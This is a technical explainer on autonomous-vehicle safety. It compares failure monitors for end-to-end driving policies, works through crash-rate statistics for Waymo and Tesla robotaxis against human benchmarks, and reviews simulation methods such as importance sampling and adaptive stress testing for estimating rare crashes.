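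| Policy | Monitor | AUROC | Failures with a warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 51% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 0.833 | 50% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | SRP | 0.868 | 73% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72% | 1.16 s |
| VAD | SRP | 0.853 | 71% | 1.23 s |

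Missed failures count as zero seconds in the average warning time. Among the failures SRP detected, the average was about 1.4 seconds for DriveTransformer and 1.7 seconds for VAD, out of a possible two seconds.

The share of failures with a warning overstates how well a monitor predicts failure, because a single flagged frame anywhere in the two seconds counts as a warning. On DriveTransformer, a monitor that compares planning costs across alternative scenes had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance, yet it gave a warning for 32% of failures. SRP's 50% is an improvement of only 18 percentage points over that. A false-alarm rate of 5% means three minutes of alarm in every hour of harmless driving.

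The thresholds in the table were set using the test routes, which wouldn't be possible in a real car. Liang and colleagues therefore also fixed the thresholds in advance and ran the probes on 220 new routes. SRP warned of 69 to 72% of failures, with false alarms on 2.7 to 6.4% of harmless frames. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, it warned of 50 to 68% of failures. This is good evidence that a probe transfers to new simulated routes. But each policy had its own probe, and nobody tested whether a probe trained on one policy works on another. A probe's weights apply to one network's features, so a retrained version of the same policy may also need a new probe.

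### Does the monitor need to look inside?

SRP's advantage may come from the failure labels rather than the internal tokens. SRP was trained on labelled failures, while the other monitors judge risk using formulas or sampled scenes. A fairer test would include a classifier trained on the same labels but given only information visible from outside the policy, such as the car's speed and planned path.

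*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether signals from the VAD planner can predict its failures on nuScenes data. It defines a failure as a planned path that is, on average, more than 2 metres from the human driver's. A classifier that used 512 internal numbers from the planner predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.868. A classifier that used only 24 external numbers, describing the car's motion, the route command and six planned waypoints, reached 0.924. Adding the internal numbers to the external ones did not improve prediction by a statistically clear margin.

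Speed probably explains some of the external classifier's success, since a faster car covers more ground and its errors in metres tend to be larger. But the internal numbers also gave no clear gain when failure meant coming too close to another road user or touching the road boundary, which the external inputs don't describe. The result was similar for LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images. Adding internal features changed its AUROC by −0.014 (95% interval −0.035 to 0.008), so any benefit was at most very small.

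These tests used recorded drives, and a policy's internal signals might matter more in closed loop, where its mistakes build up. But the SRP results agree with these tests. When Liang and colleagues removed the ego tokens from the trained DriveTransformer probe, the share of failures with a warning dropped from 68% to 41%, while removing the map tokens hardly changed it. The ego tokens describe the car's motion and intended actions, much of which an outside monitor can read from its speed and planned path. Until someone trains an external classifier on the same simulated failures, SRP is stronger evidence that training on failures helps than that access to the network's internals does.

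### Checking a path against its stated reasons

A vision-language-action model takes images and text and outputs actions, and some also write out their reasoning. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes a short justification, such as slowing for a red light, and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The paper's monitor checks whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre.

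The check is meaningful only if the reasoning is sound. The researchers judged 150 examples by hand and found that a third of the justifications were unreliable, mostly because they described the scene wrongly. One cited the need to keep a distance from the car ahead, but that car was in another lane. Justifications for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

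For the 100 reliable examples, a language model judge rated how well the text matched the path from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. The judge made mistakes on bends when it had only raw coordinates. In one case, the text described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, but the road curved right and the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The car had in fact moved left within its lane, from 1.0 metre right of the centre to 0.5 metres left of it, which matched the text. When the monitor also gave the judge positions relative to the lane, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of mismatches caught, rose from 0.61 to 0.82 for the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5. The other three judges also improved.

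Human reviewers separately labelled which of the paths were unsafe:

| Path | Contradicts the reasoning | Matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7 | 2 |
| Safe | 19 | 72 |

Of the contradictory paths, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. But even a perfect consistency monitor would raise 26 alarms here, 19 of them for safe paths, and would miss two of the nine unsafe paths. The version with Opus 5.5 raised 25 alarms and caught the same seven unsafe paths.

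A consistent plan can be unsafe because the reasoning and the path come from the same model and the same images. Another of the unreliable justifications described a plan to move left to overtake, towards an oncoming car. A path that followed this plan would pass the consistency check. The text can also leave out the hazard. If it mentions keeping a distance from the car ahead but not a cyclist coming from the right, a path that keeps the distance and hits the cyclist matches the text.

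The table also leaves out cases in which the reasoning was unreliable, including eight of the 17 unsafe paths among all 150 examples. The researchers removed these cases before testing the monitor, but a car on the road has no human reviewer to filter them out.

Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second. One of the judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took 3.75 seconds per check, so it could check only one plan in 38. A model that outputs probabilities instead of text took about 0.1 seconds per check, but its F1 score was 0.65.

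### How they compare with a Gaussian-process model of behaviour

The Gaussian-process (GP) monitor differs from the three newer monitors in what it needs and where it can be used:

| | GP behaviour model | RiskMonitor | SRP | Reasoning check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure data | None, but needs safe human drives | Plans that cross recorded paths | The policy's failures in simulation | None |
| Access to internals | None | Planning and motion tokens | Actor, ego and map tokens | None, but needs written reasoning and a lane map |
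| Independence from the policy's mistakes | High if it measures context separately | Low | Low | Low |
| Use across policies | Any with comparable outputs | Retrain for each | Retrain for each | Any that writes its reasoning |

Unlike the GP, a monitor trained on failure data can learn that some odd actions are harmless. But it depends on past failures. If engineers use the same crashes to improve the policy, the updated version will fail in other situations, and the monitor will have no examples of those failures until they happen.

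Monitoring a policy's plans doesn't always require failure data, though. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents Sentinel, a monitor for robots that handle objects, and calibrates it only on successful runs. The robot predicts a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. Sentinel measures how much the old and new plans differ where they overlap in time. A stuck robot may still produce consistent plans, so a vision-language model separately checks from video whether the task is progressing. Together, the two checks detected over 97% of failures in tests of simulated and real robots. A driving policy that steadily follows a wrong plan would also pass a consistency check, and a monitor of task progress may detect the problem too late, because a car heading towards a wall can appear to be making progress until it hits the wall.

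Independence matters most when a monitor is supposed to catch what the policy misses. If the policy misses 30% of some type of hazard and the monitor misses 30% for unrelated reasons, both miss only 9%. If the monitor reads the policy's tokens and misses the same hazards, both miss 30%. A GP has the same problem if it takes the gap ahead from the policy's own perception, because the gap looks clear when the policy misses a car. *FuzzRisk* (2025) offers one way to reduce this dependence. It compares objects found by the vehicle's ordinary 3D detector with objects found separately in a depth map, and treats disagreement as a sign of collision risk. Both can still fail together, for example if they rely on the same dirty camera.

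### What braking can and cannot repair

An alarm prevents a crash only if the car can do something useful in the time left. Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. If it brakes at a rate a after a delay d, it can stop in time only if the warning comes at least

t = v / (2a) + d

seconds before it would otherwise have hit the obstacle. On a dry road, with braking at 7 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, that is 1.3 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 100 km/h. SRP's test counted only warnings in the last two seconds before a failure. At 100 km/h, even the earliest of these would be too late to stop the car, although it would reduce the impact speed to about 38 km/h.

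Braking works best against a stationary obstacle or a red light that the car hasn't yet reached, but it can't stop an oncoming vehicle. If two cars approach each other at 50 km/h and one brakes hard a second before they would have met, they still collide at a closing speed of about 70 km/h instead of 100. This may partly explain why so many frontal crashes remained in the RiskMonitor test. Avoiding them usually requires steering, and a fallback that steers needs information about free space. If that information comes from the policy that has just failed, the fallback may steer into the object the policy missed.

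Stopping can also create a hazard, for example if the car halts on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane, or brakes so hard that the driver behind may hit it. Once the car has stopped, the policy receives the same scene as input and may produce the same bad plan, so a person or a different planner has to get the car moving again.

False alarms therefore limit how drastic the response can be. In the Centaur experiment, the cautious fallback reduced at-fault collisions but also eliminated most of the car's progress along the route. Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their alarm threshold. When only the worst rating triggered an alarm, 77 to 88% of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were correct, but it caught only 27 to 42% of the mismatches. That setting suits a disruptive response such as an emergency manoeuvre. When every rating but the best triggered an alarm, the judges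 caught at least 88% of mismatches, but fewer than half the alarms were correct, which is acceptable for saving a plan for later review. Requiring two mismatches in a row is a compromise that, for one judge, raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% and lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

Neither SRP nor the reasoning monitor controlled the car in these tests. SRP was trained on drives in which nobody intervened, so its alarms may be less accurate in the situations that braking creates. Testing the fallback therefore requires closed-loop runs, with the alarm connected to the brakes, and a count of needless stops as well as crashes.

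## How many miles does it take to measure a rare crash rate?

Counting a fleet's crashes on real roads requires neither failure labels nor a model of how a safe driver behaves. But serious crashes are so rare that the fleet must drive a very long way before the count gives a reliable crash rate. The distance needed depends on how severe a crash must be to count and how much safer than human drivers the fleet actually is.

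### A record with no crashes

Suppose crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λn, and the chance of having none is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

After n miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

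A million miles without a crash therefore supports a claim of at most 3 crashes per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to support such a claim about deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting the limit equal to that rate gives

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

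A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The report uses a binomial formula, which gives the same answer when events are this rare. One death raises the limit from 3/n to 4.74/n, so the fleet would then need to drive 435 million miles.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe has only a 22% chance. Even a fleet ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time.

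### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Real fleets have some crashes, so the practical task is to show that their rate is lower than the human one. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

n = λ₁ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing if it really is that good. For a 20% improvement, λ₁ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is 11.3 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 99. The gap of 25 deaths is only two and a half times the standard deviation of the fleet's count, which is about 10. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

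Both figures follow from the formula, but the formula uses a normal approximation that is slightly optimistic here and much too optimistic when few deaths are expected. An exact test finds the largest number of deaths that would still rule out the human rate, then calculates how often the fleet would have that many deaths or fewer.

| True reduction in deaths | RAND's formula | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
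| 5% | 215 billion miles | about 223 billion |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | about 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 180 million | 580 million |

The huge distances are for detecting small improvements. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths needs to drive 580 million miles, and it passes if no more than two deaths occur over that distance.

Rates of more frequent events take fewer miles to measure. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in RAND's data, so demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries, compared with 11 billion for deaths. The human benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that takes decades to collect its miles may beat only an outdated benchmark.

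### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. For example, if 55 fewer serious crashes is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had 58.

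| Outcome | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals use exact Poisson limits on Waymo's count. They treat the human rate as known because it comes from billions of miles, so its uncertainty adds little. For three crashes, the lower limit is 0.62 and the upper limit is 8.77. If the true average were 0.62, three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

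Chance can't explain reductions this large, but the serious-injury figure is sensitive to a few cases. Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a crash's severity as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

### What counts as a crash

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The researchers read each incident description from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million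 miles for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

That judgement about reporting makes an enormous difference to the result:

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
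| Definitely or possibly police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Definitely police-reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it counts even minor Waymo crashes, such as a bumped mirror, but only those human crashes that were reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of human crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues used the middle row to be cautious. Their classification is subjective, though for each case either at least two of the three researchers agreed or all three settled it by discussion.

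Waymo and IIHS report similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but from very different rates. Waymo puts its own rate at 0.67 per million miles and the human rate at 3.77, while IIHS puts them at 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo counts any alleged injury, raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the gap must come from the choice of streets and boundaries. Waymo's comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, and the IIHS comparison shows 76% fewer. Both reductions are large, but the agreement is less independent than it looks, because both comparisons use the same federal crash reports and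 Waymo's own mileage.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction, because airbags can deploy in an empty car and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in cars of all ages. It is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with robotaxis, but a low standard for a machine that can't drive drunk. Newer human-driven cars provide a somewhat stricter benchmark. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

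### What the record supports about deaths

IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with that rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. With no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

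The longer record is still too short for a firm claim. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately, but its category of serious injury or death contains three crashes, so between none and three of those were fatal. If none were, the upper limit over 271.3 million miles is 1.1 per 100 million. If all three were, it is 2.9, which doesn't rule out the human rate of 2.2. (That rate counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, so it isn't comparable with RAND's 1.09, which counts people killed.)

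Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, but it can claim fewer crashes in the combined category of serious injury and death. Deaths may well have fallen too, since speeding and drunk driving cause many of them, but the crash count hasn't established that.

### Nine crashes in half a million miles

Jacobs describes a much smaller record in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, over about 500,000 miles. That is 18 per million miles, or one per 55,000. The exact 95% confidence limits for a count of nine are 4.12 and 17.08, so the interval for the rate runs from one crash per 121,000 miles to one per 29,000.

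The article compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. That rate is probably too low, because it counts crashes while a fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. The human rate should therefore count crashed vehicles too. According to Waymo, Americans have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, or about one crashed vehicle per 300,000 miles.

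Even by that fairer benchmark, human drivers would have had only 1.7 crashes in 500,000 miles, and the chance of nine or more is below 1 in 10,000. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation for the gap, but different definitions of a crash might explain it. Tesla's nine include hitting an animal and a bump while reversing. If only two of the nine would have been reported to the police, roughly the share that IIHS found across all companies, the rate would be 4 per million miles with an interval from 0.5 to 14, which easily includes the human rate. That share is probably too low for Tesla, because federal rules changed in June 2025 to exclude much of the trivial damage that companies previously had to report.

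On the other hand, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor, ready to intervene, and presumably prevented some crashes. The crash count therefore reflects the policy and the monitor together, and the policy alone would probably have done worse.

The mileage is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) puts it at about 700,000 miles through November, which would lower the rate to 13 per million. It also reports 14 crashes by mid-January over an estimated 800,000 miles, a figure that is Electrek's own extrapolation (Electrek, 2026). Those numbers give an interval of one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles, only a little narrower than before.

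Nine crashes are also too few to show a trend. Boshouwers notes in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that only two of the nine came in the last two months, which might mean progress. But if the miles were spread evenly over the five months and the crash rate had not changed, two or fewer would still fall in the last two months 23% of the time.

A newer report, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026), covers a claim Tesla made in July about cars without monitors. The rule of 3/n gives an upper limit of 7.9 notable incidents per million miles, however Tesla defines "notable". If it means an injury crash, human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance by Waymo's benchmark for Austin, and none 29% of the time. The claim is therefore compatible with the cars driving much better than people or somewhat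 worse.

EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two crashes from mid-June to mid-July in which other drivers hit stationary Teslas. Tesla's cars may have been blameless, but the human benchmarks count crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison includes both crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, November 2026) describes eight crashes within about two months of the Cybercab's launch, but a crash rate also requires the distance driven. Companies must report crashes but not miles, so, as IIHS points out, it is impossible to say how common crashes are for any company that keeps its mileage private.

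### When the software, roads or rules change

The Poisson formulas assume a constant rate of recorded crashes per mile. In practice, engineers keep changing the software, the fleet moves into new places, and regulators change what companies must report.

A pooled crash rate is the average of each version's rate, weighted by its miles. If older versions drove 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and the newest has driven 20 million with 1.8, the pooled rate is 0.69. The newest version's rate is three times as high, but it raises the pooled rate by only 15%. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles would leave too few for each version, and says it judges new software through a separate safety process before release. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of the service so far. But a passenger riding with this month's software needs the rate for that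 version, which is practically impossible to measure for serious crashes. A release with ten times Waymo's overall serious-injury crash rate would have an 11% chance of driving 20 million miles without such a crash.

A fleet-wide average crash rate is weak evidence about one kind of place, such as the construction zones involved in Waymo's 2026 recall. If construction zones made up 0.5% of the 271.3 million miles (an invented share), the record would include only 1.4 million miles in them. Even with no serious crashes there, the upper limit on the serious-crash rate would be 2.2 per million miles, about ten times the human average for all streets. Once engineers correct a fault, the old miles in those zones come from software the company no longer uses, so it has to collect evidence there almost from zero.

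The mix of roads can change a crash rate even if the driving stays the same. In the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) notes that the share of non-highway miles in Tesla's driver-supervised system rose from 36% to 42% between its reports of November 2025 and October 2026. If crashes are three times as frequent per mile off the highway, that shift alone raises the overall rate by 7%. Miles in one setting are also weak evidence about another. Waymo's comparison includes no freeway driving and little or no snow, so its results don't necessarily apply to a winter motorway.

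The June 2025 change in federal reporting rules also makes crash rates from before and after it hard to compare. A company whose cars have minor collisions as often as before will file fewer reports, so its crash rate will appear to fall. Injury and airbag crashes are more reliable for comparisons over time because companies had to report them under both versions of the rules.

Crashes may not be independent either. A faulty update can cause the same error in hundreds of cars in one week. One crash can also kill several people, but RAND's calculation treats each death as a separate event. Both kinds of clustering make the count vary more than a Poisson distribution implies, so the intervals above are somewhat too narrow.

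### Starting from earlier evidence

The calculations so far use only the miles driven and the number of crashes. A Bayesian analysis would also use what engineers already know about the policy from earlier versions, test tracks and simulation. Ignoring this evidence makes the required distance longer than necessary.

The Bayesian method also gives a more natural kind of answer. A 95% confidence limit is not a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it. To get such a probability, an analyst has to start with a prior distribution, which states how likely each rate was before the new evidence. The gamma distribution is convenient for this and underlies the formula for short tests in the discussion of risk scores. In its simplest form, with α = 1 and a prior weight of β miles, the 95% upper limit after n miles without a crash is

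λ = 3 / (β + n)

The prior has the same effect as β extra miles without a crash. If earlier evidence is equivalent to 200 million miles without a death, the fleet needs to drive only 75 million more to reach RAND's 275 million.

The difficulty is deciding what the earlier evidence is worth. Here are three priors applied to IIHS's finding of no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, with limits per 100 million miles:

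| Weight of the prior | Limit before driving | Limit after 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 6.0 |
| 50 million miles | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 500 million miles | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Only the third analyst can claim a rate below the human 2.2, and that analyst already believed it before the cars drove any miles. The 50 million miles hardly changed the answer. The third analyst may still be right, but a critic should examine the evidence behind the 500 million rather than the crash record.

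Waymo has some evidence of this kind from reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This supports a prior that favours fewer deaths, but it can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause, because every case was originally a crash between human drivers.

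Priors are most useful after a software update, when the old record is only partly relevant. An analyst can give the old miles and crashes a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a new Waymo release drives 20 million miles and has one serious-injury crash. With no weight on the old record, the estimate is 0.05 per million miles, but the 95% interval reaches 0.28 and so includes the human rate of 0.21. If the 271.3 million old miles and their three crashes get a weight of 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.03 and the upper end of the interval to 0.13, which rules out the human rate. This conclusion depends on the new release being somewhat like the old ones, so the analyst should choose the weight before seeing the results and also report the result with a weight of zero.

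### Crash records and anomaly scores

None of these crash records shows whether an anomaly score predicts crashes. Waymo, IIHS and the reports on Tesla count crashes but don't measure how far the cars' behaviour departed from that of safe human drivers. Cars with a low crash rate could have high or low anomaly scores. Validating the score would require scoring the cars first and then measuring the crash rate of those same cars.

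The records also don't establish whether end-to-end policies are safe. Waymo's system is a hybrid, so its results can't be credited to a single learned network. Tesla's system is closer to purely end-to-end, but its 2025 record includes the monitors' interventions and is too small and poorly documented to judge the approach.

The IIHS data suggest one way crash rates and anomaly scores could diverge. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. If they achieved this partly by keeping longer gaps than people do, a two-sided anomaly score would have penalised those gaps even though they helped prevent crashes.

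## Can simulation and near-miss statistics estimate rare crashes sooner?

Road miles accumulate too slowly to measure the serious-crash rate of each software release. Simulation lets engineers run dangerous situations as often as they like, and near-miss statistics use events far more common than crashes. Either method can produce an estimate within weeks, but each relies on an assumption about the real world.

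A simulation usually estimates the probability of a crash within one type of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in. A crash rate also requires the frequency of each scenario on the road:

crashes per mile = Σ (encounters with the scenario per mile) × (probability of a crash in it)

If vehicles cut in once every 20 miles and the policy crashes in one of every million cut-ins, cut-ins cause 5 crashes per 100 million miles. If the encounter rate is off by a factor of two, so is the crash estimate. A total across scenarios also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to simulate.

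### Plain simulation

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws scenarios at random with their real-world frequencies and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is P, an estimate from n runs has a relative standard error of

√((1 − P) / (nP))

For rare failures, the relative error of the estimated failure probability is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if P, the probability of failure per run, is one in a million.

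Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for autonomous trucks in runs that took about 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine. Using many machines would shorten the wait, but the runs would still cost about $1.6 million at the paper's price of $1.20 an hour. A large company could afford that once, but it would have to pay again for every scenario and every release. Their 2,000 Monte Carlo runs produced no collisions, so the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the collision rate at 0.15%, which is 1,500 times higher than a rate of one in a million.

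### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Engineers draw each scenario x from a distribution q that contains more dangerous cases than the real-world distribution p, and weight each result by the ratio of the two:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a scenario is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

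Suppose a truck hits the vehicle ahead whenever its sensors overestimate the gap by more than 4.75 standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, the probability of a crash is about one in a million. If engineers instead draw the errors from a Gaussian centred on 4.75 rather than 0, about half the runs end in a crash, and 540 runs are enough to estimate the original probability with a relative error of 10%.

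A poor choice of q can give a precise but badly wrong estimate. Suppose the same truck also brakes hard, and the driver behind runs into it, whenever its sensors underestimate the gap by more than 4 standard deviations. The true failure probability is then 33 in a million. But a Gaussian centred on +4.75 almost never produces errors below −4, so the estimate stays at one in a million with the same standard error of 10%. Repeating the analysis with very different sampling distributions can expose the mistake only if one of them samples the missing failures.

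*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to reduce road testing, calls the choice of q the main challenge of the method, particularly with many variables. If engineers increase the standard deviation of every Gaussian disturbance by 50%, 1,000 weighted runs with one disturbance estimate an average about as precisely as 830 ordinary runs. With 40 independent disturbances, a few very large weights dominate the result, and the 1,000 runs are no more precise than one ordinary run.

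Adaptive methods improve q after each batch of runs. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate results for failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, though on numerical examples rather than a driving policy.

Subset simulation, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also discusses, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten brings two vehicles within 3 metres, and one in ten of those brings them within 2 metres. After six such steps, the probability is one in a million. If the runs at each step are independent, about 32,000 runs in total would estimate it with a relative error of 10%. The method works well if crashes develop through increasingly close calls, but it can miss a rare sensor fault that causes a collision during ordinary driving without a near miss first.

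### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way to make a system fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. A reinforcement-learning agent plays against the vehicle. At each time step it chooses a disturbance a, such as an error in the perceived position of a nearby car. In Warner and colleagues' version, it receives these rewards:

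- log p(a) at each step, which makes improbable disturbances costly
- zero at the end if the vehicle crashes
- a large penalty at the end if the vehicle doesn't crash, which is larger the further it stayed from other vehicles

Warner and colleagues used this method on a scenario in which a vehicle cuts in front of the truck. They compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous disturbances so far, generates new ones from the model, and repeats. After training, the results were:

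| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The 94.6% crash rate was measured against an opponent trained to cause crashes, so it does not estimate the failure rate on the road. The method also tends to find the same failure repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) had already reported this problem, along with a tendency to find crashes that no vehicle could avoid. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied failures, but four of its nine collisions were also unavoidable because the truck could not brake hard enough to stop in time.

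The 3.1% isn't a failure rate either, even though diffusion-based sampling aims to produce failures in their natural proportions:

p(x | failure) = f(x) p(x) / P(failure)

A model can learn which failures are more common than others without learning the failure probability. Engineers could use the trained model as the proposal distribution q in importance sampling, but they would have to compute its density and check that it covers all the important failures.

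The "most probable failure" depends on the noise model. Warner and colleagues assumed Gaussian errors as an upper limit for sensors, rather than measuring the errors of real ones. For the distance to a vehicle 50 metres ahead, they used a standard deviation of 2 metres. They also summed log-probabilities over time steps, which treats the errors as independent. Under that assumption, an error of more than two standard deviations in the same direction for 20 steps in a row has a probability of about 10⁻³³. If a real sensor's errors persist, the probability could be closer to 2%. A sensor with smaller but persistent errors would therefore stay within the limit and might still be more dangerous than the simulated one.

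Adaptive stress testing is more useful for finding faults than for measuring how often they occur. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, the learned noise caused a collision in all 200 new runs, which points to a systematic weakness that engineers can investigate. Lee also describes a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Engineers could use it to check a new release against the old one without estimating a crash rate for either.

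### A Gaussian process as a stand-in for the simulator

The earlier sections used a Gaussian process (GP) to predict a safe driver's action. A GP can also predict a simulation's result from the scenario's settings, and its predictions can be used to choose which scenario to run next. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) does this with settings such as the car's speed, its starting position and an obstacle's speed.

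Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a GP to map the boundary between safe and failing scenarios. After each round of simulations, they refit the GP and choose three new scenarios:

1. One where the GP is most uncertain, to search for undiscovered failures.
2. One near the predicted boundary, to locate it more exactly.
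3. One inside the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to its real-world frequency.

Early rounds favour common scenarios in the first two choices, and later rounds spread out to rarer ones. At the end, the GP predicts the result at each point x of a 500 × 500 grid, and the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ Σ p(x) g(x) / Σ p(x)

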